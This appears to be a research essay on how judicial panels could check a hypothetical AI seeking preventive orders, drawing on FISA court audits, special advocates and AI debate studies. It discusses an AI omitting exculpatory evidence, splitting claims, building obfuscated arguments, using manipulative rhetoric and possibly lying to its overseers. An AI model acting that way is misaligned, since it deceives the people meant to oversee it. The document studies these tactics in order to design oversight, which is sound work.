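Hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were, affected judges too. In one experiment, judges read about a penalty that a court had imposed on a prisoner for filing a baseless lawsuit, then learned how the appeal had ended. Of those told that the appeal court had upheld the penalty, 82% said this had been the most likely outcome, compared with 40% or fewer of those told of a different outcome. A panel that refused an order shortly before an attack might therefore decide that the warning signs had been obvious, and become too willing to grant the next application.

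However, judges resisted hindsight when they ruled on police searches. Asked whether to grant a warrant to search a car, 24% of one group said yes. Another group learned that an officer had already searched the car without a warrant and found drugs and a murder weapon, and 28% ruled the search lawful. That difference could easily be due to chance. *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight* (Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich, 2011) repeated the comparison in three experiments with 900 judges. Knowing the result distorted the judges' estimates of what a search was likely to find, but it did not change their rulings on whether the search was legal.

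Guthrie and colleagues suggest that the detailed rules on searches prompt judges to stop and think. If so, that is a reason not to make the panel's decision depend entirely on a threat probability. A panel that compares the AI's probability with a threshold for granting its request is making the kind of estimate that hindsight distorted, and it would at first lack the body of past cases that seems to have protected judges in the search experiments.

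Experience alone might not fix this. Judges who issue search warrants receive a report of what each search found, so they could learn how accurate their estimates are. But *How Bayesian Are Judges?*, a study based on interviews with 30 judges, concludes that they do not update their beliefs this way at all.

These experiments probably make judges look worse than they are. In *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, a review of the research, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017) call judges excellent decision makers on the whole. They warn that researchers look for failings, and that no study gives a usable estimate of how many real cases judges decide wrongly.

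### Judges who receive risk scores

There is some evidence from real courts on how judges respond to algorithmic risk scores. In Dane County, Wisconsin, Imai, Jiang and colleagues ran what they believe was the first randomised trial of such scores with judges deciding real criminal cases (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020). The algorithm used criminal history and age to score arrested people on their risk of missing a court date or committing a new crime. Court staff calculated the scores in every case but gave them to the judge only in even-numbered cases. The judge also had a sworn police account of the incident, and sometimes heard more from the lawyers.

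The preliminary results cover 1,891 cases. The judge released 705 of 948 people (74.4%) without requiring a cash payment when given the scores, and 705 of 943 (74.8%) when not. A trial of this size could miss a real change of about four percentage points in either direction. There were also tentative signs that the scores made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men, effects that may offset each other in the average.

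So an algorithm's score does not automatically determine a judge's decision. But these scores came without any argument, and bail judges see similar cases all the time. A panel hearing a prevention application would have little experience of such threats, few other sources of information, and an AI before it that could explain and defend its score. Ignoring the score may have been good judgement in Dane County, where the researchers found that the algorithm's recommendations might be too severe unless new crimes were considered very harmful. In other cases, ignoring an accurate warning could lead to deaths.

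### When information should persuade

If the AI persuades the panel mainly by informing it, its skill may be an advantage, because judges should change their minds when they learn new facts that bear on the case. This argument holds when the information is true, representative of what the AI knows or could easily find out, and possible for the panel to check. The experiments give reasons to doubt that persuasive AI will meet these conditions without outside pressure.

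Suppose a prevention AI makes 37 factual claims, as the AI did in a typical conversation in 2026, and seven are false, close to the average error rate in the 2025 study. If the panel checks five claims at random, it has about a one-in-three chance of finding no errors. Checking all 37 at ten minutes each would take over six hours. A length limit that kept the AI to 12 claims would cut that to two hours.

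Even if all the AI's claims were accurate, they could still be unrepresentative, because the AI could leave out whatever weakens its case. It could also split one suspicious purchase into separate claims about the supplier, the price, the date and the delivery address. The panel would then see four true claims based on one piece of evidence. If people respond to the number of claims, this could make the AI's case more persuasive even to a panel that checks each one.

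AI can make courts more accurate when the information can be checked. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for cases in which the court hears only one side because the defendant has not responded. The assistant compares the case file with a fixed list of legal requirements and cites the documents behind each recommendation. On requirements that took a lot of searching, it cut reviewers' errors by up to 62% and their time by up to 34%. But this assistant had no stake in the result. An AI arguing for its own preventive measures does, and even its correct citations would not show what it had left out.

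Checking also depends on careful reading. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), experienced Polish adjudicators marked AI-written rulings in a professional exam. The rulings failed badly, but one judge said such text "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Better models will probably make fewer mistakes that a careful reader could catch, which would make a one-sided selection of facts harder to notice.

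### From paid volunteers to a panel

Judges would probably be harder to persuade than the participants in these experiments, who were online volunteers with no duty to get the answer right. The participants discussed political questions, which facts rarely settle, and had minutes to decide. A panel of judges could have days, expert staff and an obligation to give written reasons, which Guthrie and colleagues think could encourage more careful thought. Knowledge also helps a little, as the AI's lead over humans was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

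Other differences favour the AI. Most people already know something about taxes or immigration, but a panel may know nothing about a particular laboratory except what the AI tells it. Judges who have time and staff do not always use them. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (2025) examined a random sample of search warrants in Utah and found cases in which judicial review had clearly failed. Guthrie and colleagues report that many judges admit time pressure leads to worse decisions. A prevention AI would often be asking for an urgent ruling.

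Some experiments on AI debate are closer to a hearing because a judge has to choose an answer, though the judge may be another AI, as in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025). The large persuasion experiments measured only how far opinions moved. A 13-point change in agreement with a policy does not mean that the same AI could raise a panel's estimate of a threat from 12% to 25%. But a much smaller change might be enough. An AI that plans its investigation around the threshold will bring many cases that fall almost exactly on it, and in those cases a change of one percentage point in the panel's estimate could decide the ruling.

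## How well have human courts done when they hear only the side seeking to prevent harm?

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's work is close to what a panel hearing a prevention AI would do. Since 1978 it has ruled on government requests to secretly watch suspected spies and terrorists, and it usually hears only from the government. Its judges have approved applications that contained serious errors and omissions. Inspectors who could read the FBI's own files, rather than the judges, found these problems, sometimes years later.

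### From suspicion to court order

The court gets its powers from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). The Department of Justice (DOJ) has an internal watchdog, and the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) describes how an application for surveillance or a secret search reaches a judge:

1. An FBI agent writes up the facts that make the target look like a foreign power or its agent. Several layers of FBI supervisors and lawyers have to approve the request.
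2. A Justice Department lawyer turns it into an application, and the agent confirms that the facts are accurate.
3. The department sends the court a draft. The court can ask questions, and the department can revise the draft in response.
4. The FBI's director or deputy director certifies that normal investigative methods could not reasonably obtain the information. The attorney general approves the application and the department files it.
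5. A judge decides, ex parte, whether there is probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent and is using the phone line, account or building in question. An order against a US person, such as a citizen or permanent resident, lasts up to 90 days, and the government can apply to renew it.

Probable cause roughly means reasonable grounds for a belief. The US Supreme Court has declined to express it as a percentage, so an applicant can't aim for it as precisely as a prevention AI could aim for a 25% threshold.

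Judges also issue ordinary search warrants after hearing only from the police, but a defendant may be able to challenge the warrant later. Surveillance orders are rarely challenged because most targets never learn of them. In 2025, orders for electronic surveillance covered between 500 and 999 people. That year, the government gave notice in only six criminal proceedings that it intended to use certain FISA material, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026).

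### What an approval rate can show

The Department of Justice (2026) told Congress that in 2025 the government filed 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance, and that the court approved surveillance in all 250. Critics have long cited figures like this as evidence that the court is a rubber stamp.

The count leaves out what happens to the drafts. The government has to submit a draft at least seven days before it wants the court to consider the matter. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which publishes its own figures, counts a draft as denied if the government drops it after learning that the court would refuse. It also counts substantive changes that the court's review made to a proposed order. On this basis, the results for surveillance and physical searches look different:

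| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 308 | 257 |
| Granted without substantive changes | 228 | 157 |
| Modified | 64 | 82 |
| Denied in part | 15 | 15 |
| Denied in full | 0 | 3 |

In 2025 the court changed or refused at least part of 100 applications out of 257, or 39%, up from 26% in 2024, when one application was still pending at the end of the year. A change might shorten the surveillance, revise the description of the target or add a reporting requirement. These figures understate the court's influence because they exclude cases where its questions only led the government to add facts to the application.

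An approval rate also depends on which cases the applicant brings. A government that knows roughly what the judges will accept has little reason to file weaker applications, so even a strict court could approve nearly every application it receives.

But the same argument means that a high approval rate can't show that the rulings are right. In the hypothetical laboratory cases, the AI investigated selectively and won all 40 of its applications, 30 of which concerned harmless laboratories. An AI that investigated thoroughly and applied only in the 10 cases where the threat was real would also have won every time. The modification rate could mislead too, because an AI that expected a panel to cut its orders by a quarter could make the panel look rigorous by asking for 120 days to get 90.

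To find out whether a court's rulings are sound, someone has to compare the applications with what the applicant knew.

### The Carter Page applications

The Inspector General made that comparison for four applications to surveil Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. The FBI suspected Page of working with the Russian government. Between October 2016 and June 2017, four different judges approved the initial order and three renewals.

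The Inspector General's review, published in December 2019, found 17 significant errors and omissions, seven in the first application and ten more in the renewals. The most telling concerned Page's past contacts with Russian intelligence officers, which the FBI presented as suspicious. The FBI left out that the CIA had told it Page was an approved CIA contact from 2008 to 2013 and had given the agency information about such officers. In early 2017 the FBI also interviewed the main source behind a set of reports it had relied on, and his account raised serious doubts about them. The FBI did not disclose those doubts to the court in the later renewals.

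Before the last renewal, an FBI lawyer altered an email about Page's relationship with the CIA to say he was "not a source", and later pleaded guilty to making a false statement. The inspectors found no evidence that the case agents had deliberately misled the court, but they got no satisfactory explanation for the errors. The Justice Department eventually told the court that it had lacked sufficient grounds for at least the last two orders.

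By then the surveillance had been over for two years. The judges had no way to discover what the applications had left out. Page had learned of the surveillance from press reports in April 2017 and publicly called it unjustified, but he could not see the FBI's files. The review happened because the case was politically explosive, which most applications would not be.

The case also fits the earlier point that an applicant can steer a judge without planning to. A team that believes it has the right suspect can produce a one-sided application without intending to deceive anyone. The altered email was a deliberate lie, but most of the 17 problems could have arisen without one.

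### A source for every claim

The FBI already had a system meant to keep its applications accurate. In November 2000 the surveillance court raised concerns about errors in 75 applications, and the FBI responded in 2001 with the Woods Procedures, named after the FBI lawyer who drafted them. The agent must keep a file with a document supporting each factual claim in the application. The agent and a supervisor then sign a form stating that they have checked every claim against the file. For a renewal, the agent must recheck the old claims.

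After the Page review, the Inspector General examined whether the failures went beyond that case. Inspectors visited eight FBI field offices and chose 29 court-approved applications concerning US persons. They found problems in all 25 files they could review, averaging about 20 per application. The FBI could not find the original files for the other four.

The Justice Department then reviewed the 29 applications and told the court it had found 209 errors in 27 of them. It judged four to be material, meaning they could have influenced the decision on probable cause. The inspectors identified another 209 claims that the files did not adequately support, although the FBI later found support elsewhere. Together, these made over 400 breaches of the procedures. The FBI also checked its records for more than 7,000 applications from January 2015 to March 2020, and at least 183 files were missing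 or incomplete.

Most of the 209 errors were probably harmless. They included 42 wrong dates and 93 claims that differed from the source document in ways the department considered unimportant. The department concluded that none of the 209 errors affected the findings of probable cause. However, it was assessing its own work, and the inspectors did not independently judge which errors mattered. One error the department classed as immaterial was a statement that a target had returned from a country that posed a counterintelligence threat, when the document in the file named a country on a different continent.

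The procedures have a deeper weakness that better compliance would not fix. They only check whether a document supports each sentence in the application, so they don't cover facts that the agent leaves out. An application could pass while omitting everything in the suspect's favour.

The audit had the same weakness, because the inspectors did not look for omitted information. Even so, two of the four material errors that came to light were omissions. One application reported that a target had expressed support for an organisation but left out evidence suggesting he had done so to provoke the police. Another left out a required statement about an informant's reliability. Nobody knows how many more omissions the inspectors would have found if they had looked for them. They also chose the 29 applications by judgement rather than at random, so the error rate may not be typical of the thousands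 of others.

Congress tried to address some of this in the *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2024). The government must now put the facts in an application in a sworn statement, and must identify and corroborate any information from the press or a political organisation. According to the ODNI's summary of the law, applicants must also certify that the application is complete and include potentially exculpatory information they know of. An application to renew surveillance of a US person must summarise what intelligence the earlier surveillance produced, which gives the judge some of the feedback that courts usually lack.

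These duties would have covered the CIA's information about Page, which the FBI had. They would do less about a prevention AI that avoided looking for such information. A more useful provision here requires applications for surveillance of US persons to summarise the investigative techniques already used. A judge who reads that the FBI never tried an obvious check can at least ask why.

### Advisers to the surveillance court

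Since the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, the court has also been able to hear from someone other than the government. The judges can appoint an outside expert, called an amicus curiae (Latin for "friend of the court", plural amici), to advise them. The Act requires them to do so when an application raises a new or significant question of law, unless they find this inappropriate, and allows it in other cases.

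Amici have mostly dealt with legal questions. The privacy group EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)* lists examples, including whether the government could keep telephone records after the law changed and whether it could use certain tracking devices that might also collect the content of messages. The problems in the Page applications were factual, so the 2015 rule did not require an amicus. Appointments are also rare. In 2024 the surveillance court and its appeal court made seven, involving five people, while the government submitted 352 applications of all kinds.

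An amicus may still affect a ruling. In January 2025 the court appointed one to address new legal issues raised by a classified FBI surveillance technique, then denied the FBI's request. According to the ODNI (2025), the judge found no probable cause to believe that a foreign power or its agent was using each of the places the FBI wanted to monitor. The court might have denied the request without the amicus, but the case shows that it can reject an argument the government cares about.

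The 2024 law required the court to appoint amici for its yearly reviews of Section 702, a large surveillance programme, unless an appointment would be inappropriate or cause undue delay. But it also limited amici to the specific issues that the court identifies, so an amicus who notices a weakness that the judge has missed may have no right to raise it. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, argued against this limit in the Senate. In *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein* (2026), she also objected that the law favours former government personnel as amici, and that the court still hears only from the government in too many cases.

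A less noticed part of the same law comes closer to what a prevention panel would need. For applications that target US persons, the court must designate one or more attorneys to review the evidence in the individual case and report any material weaknesses to the judge in writing. But these attorneys are reviewers, not advocates, and may recommend approval. They also start from the government's application, so they may not learn what it leaves out.

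The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains that only the government can appeal against the court's decisions, so nobody can appeal on behalf of the target. Congress could try to give amici that right, but they would probably lack the personal injury that the Constitution requires for bringing an appeal. A higher court can therefore correct a judge who wrongly refuses surveillance, but will probably never hear about one who wrongly allows it.

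Section 702, which allowed agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target, lapsed on 12 June 2026. An existing court order lets the collection continue until 17 March 2027. EPIC, which is suing to see that order, describes it as the only legal document that keeps the programme going. Congress had not renewed the law by 20 November, when Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reported that senior Democrats were pushing to do so before newly elected members take office.

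If Section 702 is not renewed, there will be no more yearly reviews for which the court must appoint amici. The rules for individual applications remain. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), officials must still swear to the facts, and the court reviews the applications ex parte.

### Special advocates in Britain and Canada

Britain and Canada have gone further in some cases where the government relies on secret evidence to detain or deport someone. They appoint a special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance who, unlike a US amicus, has a duty to represent the interests of the person excluded from the hearing. The advocate sees the evidence that the government withholds from that person and their own lawyers, and can cross-examine the government's witnesses.

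The main restriction is on contact with the person. The advocate can discuss the case freely with them before seeing the closed evidence, but afterwards needs the court's permission to communicate with them about it, because even a question could give away a secret. Suppose the closed evidence includes a claim that a man met a bomb-maker on 3 May. He may have been in hospital that day, but the advocate can't ask him where he was without revealing what the government knows.

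Britain introduced special advocates in 1997, but Canada at first had no equivalent for its security certificates, which the government used to detain and deport non-citizens it considered dangerous. A judge reviewed the secret evidence with only the government's side present. In *Charkaoui v. Canada* (2007), the Supreme Court unanimously held that this procedure was unconstitutional. The judge had neither the power to investigate independently nor the help of an opposing party who knew the case, so the hearing lacked the strengths of both the inquisitorial and the adversarial systems. The court pointed to special advocates as one way to protect secrets while treating the person more fairly, and Canada adopted them in 2008.

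In 2008, in its second ruling in Adil Charkaoui's case, Canada's Supreme Court held that the country's intelligence service had to keep its original interview notes, partly so that judges could check the service's summaries against them. The service had been destroying the notes and keeping only the summaries. The following year a judge ordered the government to disclose more of its evidence to Charkaoui. The government instead withdrew that evidence and admitted that the rest was not enough, and the case against him collapsed.

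The European Court of Human Rights considered how much a special advocate can achieve in *A and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Britain had detained foreign nationals suspected of terrorism without trial. The court accepted that special advocates could help by testing the closed evidence, but only if the detainees knew enough about the allegations to instruct them effectively. It found that a hearing was unfair if the public part of the case consisted only of general claims and the decision depended mainly on closed evidence.

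The court found that four detainees had not received a fair chance to challenge their detention. For two of them, the government had disclosed evidence about money they had allegedly moved or raised, but kept secret the evidence connecting that money to terrorism. They could have explained the transactions, but they could not respond to the secret evidence.

Neither court measured whether special advocates make rulings more accurate. The judges were applying a standard of fairness, and governments can't randomly deny detainees an advocate to find out. But both courts recognized that the person excluded from the hearing is sometimes the only one who knows the innocent explanation, and that problem affects accuracy as well as fairness.

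### From the FBI to a prevention AI

A prevention AI could easily follow the Woods Procedures. It could attach a source to every sentence in seconds, and it would probably get fewer dates wrong than a tired agent. Its application would look more trustworthy than the FBI's but could still omit the most important evidence. A panel that borrowed only these procedures from the American system would mainly remove harmless errors. The panel would also need someone with access to the AI's records to look for omissions, as the inspectors did in the Page case.

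The British and Canadian rulings suggest that a liberty advocate would also need facts from the people affected. In the 40 laboratories case, the advocate could argue that suspicious equipment often has innocent uses, but only a laboratory's staff might know that theirs was for a vaccine project. If the panel can't contact the staff before it rules, the advocate can do little more than point out that they haven't been asked.

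A laboratory closure is in one respect easier to correct than surveillance, because the laboratory learns of it immediately, whereas the target of a wiretap may never find out. Once the laboratory knows, there is much less reason for secrecy, and the panel could hear from the staff within days. US federal courts already work this way when they issue a temporary restraining order without notice. The order normally expires within 14 days unless the court extends it, and the other side can ask to be heard sooner. The AI might still ask to keep secret how it found the threat, so the panel would have to decide how much to disclose. A later hearing also could not undo some measures, such as destroying a laboratory's samples.

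Personal responsibility is harder to transfer to an AI. An FBI agent who lies to the surveillance court risks prosecution, and the 2024 law requires disciplinary action against government employees who commit intentional misconduct before it. A court can't imprison an AI, and an AI that cares only about preventing harm might accept being shut down if a lie would stop an attack. An official's oath would be a poor substitute if the official could not check the application. The FBI's record suggests that losing the threat of punishment would matter mostly for deliberate lies, because that threat did not prevent hundreds of careless mistakes by people who had signed forms saying they had checked.

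The American system also depends on the number of applications staying small. The court's 11 judges handled 257 applications for surveillance and searches in 2025, or about five a week. Section 702 surveillance covered an estimated 349,823 targets that year. If each had needed a separate order, every judge would have had to decide about 87 cases a day. Congress avoided this by letting the court approve the general procedures once a year and leaving the agencies to choose the targets. A prevention AI that produced thousands of applications would create similar pressure, and the panel might approve the AI's rules for choosing targets without examining any particular laboratory.

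Speed could weaken the check even when there are few cases. The surveillance court does much of its work in the week or more between the draft and the final application, when judges can ask questions and the government can change its request. A prevention AI might say that an attack was hours away, leaving no time for that exchange. In an emergency, US law lets the attorney general authorise surveillance first and apply to the court within seven days. A panel could allow short closures on the same terms, but someone other than the AI would have to decide what counted as an emergency.

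## Does a second AI arguing for liberty make rulings more accurate?

A second AI arguing for liberty would probably make rulings more accurate, but the gain may be modest. In two recent studies, human judges became more accurate after hearing two AIs argue for opposite answers, but not after hearing only one. After hearing both sides, the judges still got 30% of answers wrong in one study and 42% in the other. They were also answering factual questions about science and health, and their mistakes did not restrict anyone.

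Researchers call it a debate when two AIs argue for opposing answers before a judge, and a consultancy when one AI argues for one answer. An ex parte hearing of a prevention application resembles a consultancy, and appointing an AI as liberty advocate would make it more like a debate.

### Why hire two partisans?

A panel could instead hire one neutral investigator to look for evidence on both sides. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, explain why this can work badly. In their model, nobody can see how hard an investigator searches, and pay can depend only on the final decision. An investigator who finds strong evidence on both sides leaves the decision unchanged, and so earns no more than one who finds nothing.

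Suppose a panel's default response to a suspicious laboratory is a week of inspections. If it sees only strong evidence of danger, it suspends the laboratory, and if it sees only strong evidence of innocence, it drops the case. If it sees both or neither, it orders the inspections. Searching for either kind of evidence takes one unit of effort and succeeds 30% of the time.

Whenever the panel departs from the default, it pays the neutral investigator a bonus. The investigator earns this bonus 30% of the time with one search and only 42% of the time with two, because the findings sometimes cancel out. The second search adds 12 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least 8.3 units (1/0.12) to make that search worthwhile.

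If the panel instead hires two advocates, it can pay each one only when the decision goes its way. An advocate wins when its own search succeeds and the other's fails, which happens 21% of the time, so a bonus of 4.8 units is enough to motivate each search. The panel then pays an average of 2 units for the two searches, compared with 3.5 for a neutral investigator. If each search succeeded half the time, no bonus would persuade the neutral investigator to do the second search, because it would be as likely to cancel a finding as to produce one.

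*Partisan Advocates* extends the model to contracts that also pay for the information an agent provides and finds that partisans still cost less than impartial agents.

A prevention AI already searches for evidence of danger, because its goal favours preventive orders. Nobody has an equally strong reason to search for innocent explanations, but a liberty advocate would. On this theory, the advocate does not need to be impartial as long as it gains something by finding what the prevention AI left out.

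### When competition reveals more

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, show that competition between interested parties can increase or reduce what a decision-maker learns. They also show that competition is sure to reveal at least as much as collusion would if and only if, roughly, each party can add any further information on its own, whatever the others do. An advocate who can only comment on the AI's file does not meet that condition.

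The theoretical results are more encouraging when both opponents can investigate. In *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, Ravindran and Cui (2020) study parties with directly opposed interests who can run independent investigations. When there are only two possibilities, such as a real threat or a harmless laboratory, the decision-maker learns the truth in every equilibrium, as long as the parties have a real stake in what the decision-maker believes. In an equilibrium, no party could do better by changing its own strategy.

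In the earlier example, 10 of the AI's 40 applications concerned real threats, which just met the panel's 25% threshold for approval. Suppose a liberty advocate investigates, proves that one of the threats is real and concedes that case. Only nine of the other 39 applications, or 23%, now concern real threats, so the panel refuses all 39.

But nine real threats would then go ahead, and the AI would get only one order, so it would do better to prove which other threats are real. Each side has a reason to keep revealing evidence until none is left, and the panel then grants the 10 justified orders and refuses the rest.

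Real competitors probably stop well short of revealing everything. Wu and Ye (2021), in an experiment also called *Competition in Persuasion*, compared one sender with two competing senders who revealed information in turn. Together, the two senders revealed more than the single sender, but still far from everything. Most of the increase came from what the second sender added, not from greater openness by the first. For a court, this suggests that an advocate's own investigation matters more than any pressure the advocate puts on the AI to be candid.

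### A flaw that neither side can find

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AIs that know more than they do. In a debate, two AIs break a complex dispute into smaller and smaller questions until they reach one that a person can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes the main result of the 2018 work as a proof that a judge with limited abilities can rule correctly on problems far too complex for that judge to solve alone.

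In a laboratory case, the AI might say that a company had no legitimate use for a machine it bought. The advocate replies that the machine was for a vaccine project. The AI says the project ended in March, and the advocate cites a letter extending it to December. The panel now only has to decide whether the letter is genuine, which it can do without understanding the biology.

The 2018 proof assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power. When their computing power is limited, a dishonest debater can use an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither side can locate. This happened in 2020, when researchers had people debate physics questions.

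Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with prime numbers. A computer can quickly show that a very large number is not prime, but finding its factors can be far harder. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, splits all the smaller numbers into ranges, and says that no range contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one range does but cannot say which.

A prevention AI could build a similar case by inferring a plot in 100 small, plausible steps. The advocate might know the method is unreliable, because the same steps would also incriminate laboratories known to be harmless. But if only one step is wrong and the advocate cannot find it, the panel is unlikely to find it either. Checking five steps at random would miss it 95% of the time.

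Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of debate in which the opponent never has to find the flaw:

1. One AI, the prover, breaks its case into smaller claims.
2. The other AI, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true.
3. The prover picks a claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach a question that a human can judge.
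5. The prover gains if it was right about the direction of the estimator's error and loses if it was wrong. The size of the gain or loss depends on the size of the error.

Suppose the case consists of ten claims, one of which is false, and neither AI knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. The prover picks one and says the estimate is too low. It gains 0.1 if the claim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if the claim is false. On average, the prover gains nothing from having hidden the flaw. The estimator can still say, without contradicting itself, that the case as a whole fails, because it is certain that one of the claims is false.

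The researchers prove that an honest estimator can on average beat a dishonest prover using a comparable amount of computing. But their upper bound on the estimator's computing grows more than eightfold with each extra claim at a given step, so the method is only practical if the prover splits its case into a few claims at a time.

An honest prover is sure to win only if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its claims produce only a small doubt about the conclusion. Formally, if each claim has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a *ρ* × *ε* chance of being wrong, where *ρ* measures how fragile the argument is. If two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, the claim that most studies support it has a *ρ* of 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. An argument that needs all 100 of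 its steps to be right has a *ρ* of 100. The original proof defined stability incorrectly, and a revision in July 2026 fixed the error.

The method rejects unstable arguments even when they are true, which the researchers describe as erring on the side of safety. But for a panel trying to prevent attacks, refusing a true warning may not be the safer mistake. If only a long chain of inferences could show that a plot was real, the method could lead the panel to refuse the order.

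### Human judges who hear one AI or two

Experiments on debate before 2025 had mixed results. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer difficult questions about a text they could not fully read. In 2023, debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could see a text that was hidden from the judge, and a 2024 study found that more persuasive AI debaters made judges more accurate in the same set-up. But another 2024 study found that when AI judges could see everything the debaters saw, debate had no consistent benefit over having the judges answer alone. Debate seems to help most when it gives the judge new information, which is encouraging here because a panel would start with very little.

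Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 human judges. The judges first chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological subject, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half started with a mistaken belief about the general subject. Some judges then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each of which had three turns of up to 100 words. Others questioned a single copy assigned to argue for either the true or the false statement. All the judges then chose again.

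In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested people with firm opinions. Half of the 68 judges accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half were sceptical of it. They assessed claims about the disease in 448 debates and 448 consultancies, and could question the AIs (versions of GPT-4o) between rounds.

| Study | What judges heard | Correct before | Correct after |
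|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | One AI | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Two AIs | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Rahman and colleagues | One AI | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Two AIs | 63.2% | 70.1% |

The debate group's 16-point gain in the 2026 study may not mean that debate made people more accurate, because the group started well below the 50% they would get by guessing. A debate that merely confused them into guessing would also have raised their score. The reported percentages imply that about 92 people judged debates and 80 judged consultancies. With groups that small, chance could explain the nine-point difference between their final scores.

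Rahman and colleagues provide stronger evidence because their two groups started at similar levels and ended 10 points apart. The benefit of debate was clearest for judges who accepted the scientific consensus. Their accuracy rose from 64% to 71% after debates and fell from 63% to 56% after consultancies. Sceptical judges improved with both formats, and the extra benefit of debate for them could be due to chance.

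In 140 of the same study's consultancies, the judge started with the right answer and a single AI argued for the wrong one. The judge kept the right answer only 49% of the time. The study assigned the AI the wrong side in about half of all consultancies. A prevention AI would usually argue for its own conclusions instead of an assigned side, but it could still be wrong at least as often. In the example where the AI investigated selectively, 30 of its 40 applications concerned harmless laboratories.

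A panel of several judges may do better than one. When Carro and colleagues combined individual answers from their human experiments into group votes, accuracy rose from 43.1% before a debate to 62.5% after it. When confident judges' votes counted for more, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. These figures come from a re-analysis of the same participants, so they are not independent evidence that debate works. In groups that talked after the debate, discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterward. A three-member panel might therefore do well to record each member's view before they confer.

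### What makes a critic useful

The evidence that a second AI would help is weaker when the judge is also an AI, as it might be in a court that received thousands of prevention applications. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90% but made no clear difference to most of the other AI judges. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Many of the models had probably learned the answers in training, so debate could do little to help them but could still mislead them.

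*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined what makes debate succeed or fail. A stronger AI solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle and defended its answer. A weaker AI then judged whether the answer was right, after hearing either the defence alone or both the defence and a critic. The critic was the same model that had produced the answer, and it was free to agree with that answer.

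Adding the critic helped in three of the five pairings of models. It raised the judges' scores by 7 to 16 points out of 100, on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. The benefit appeared only when two conditions held:

- The critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.
- The judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

Among the correct verdicts reviewed in one unsuccessful pairing, the judge had done its own checking in 67–82% without a critic but only 16–31% with one. Adding a critic seems to have made this judge do less of its own checking. A busy panel might also check less if it knew that someone else was scrutinising the application. The two conditions are a plausible explanation, but five pairings are too few to establish them as a rule.

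In the three successful pairings, the share of incorrect answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected correct answers about as often as before. In a prevention case, that would mean fewer unwarranted orders without more missed threats. On the programming problems, a second AI defending its own answer did not provide the same benefit as a critic, so extra computing alone does not explain the gain.

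Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Removing the later rounds changed at most 6% of verdicts in the successful pairings. If this also holds for human panels, one good written objection might be nearly as useful as a long hearing, which would help when the AI says an attack is close and there is little time to deliberate.

### Rhetoric still works when there is an opponent

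Judges still respond to style when an AI has an opponent. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and decide which of two suspects was guilty. The evidence in the stories stayed the same, but in most of the debates one side tried to manipulate readers by repeating an early claim to anchor them, slipping in a logical fallacy, using jargon or padding its speeches.

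These techniques shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The plausible range is about 3 to 14 points, and the study was too small to show that any single technique worked.

A liberty advocate might do better than the opponents in this experiment. The researchers wrote the manipulated speeches after the opposing ones, which they left unchanged, so no opponent could point out the manipulation. They also kept only manipulations that had already swayed at least one AI judge. Of the 30% of participants who correctly identified the manipulative side, 48% voted for it, compared with 63% of the others. Exposing such techniques could therefore be a useful part of the advocate's job, although people who spot manipulation may just be more careful readers.

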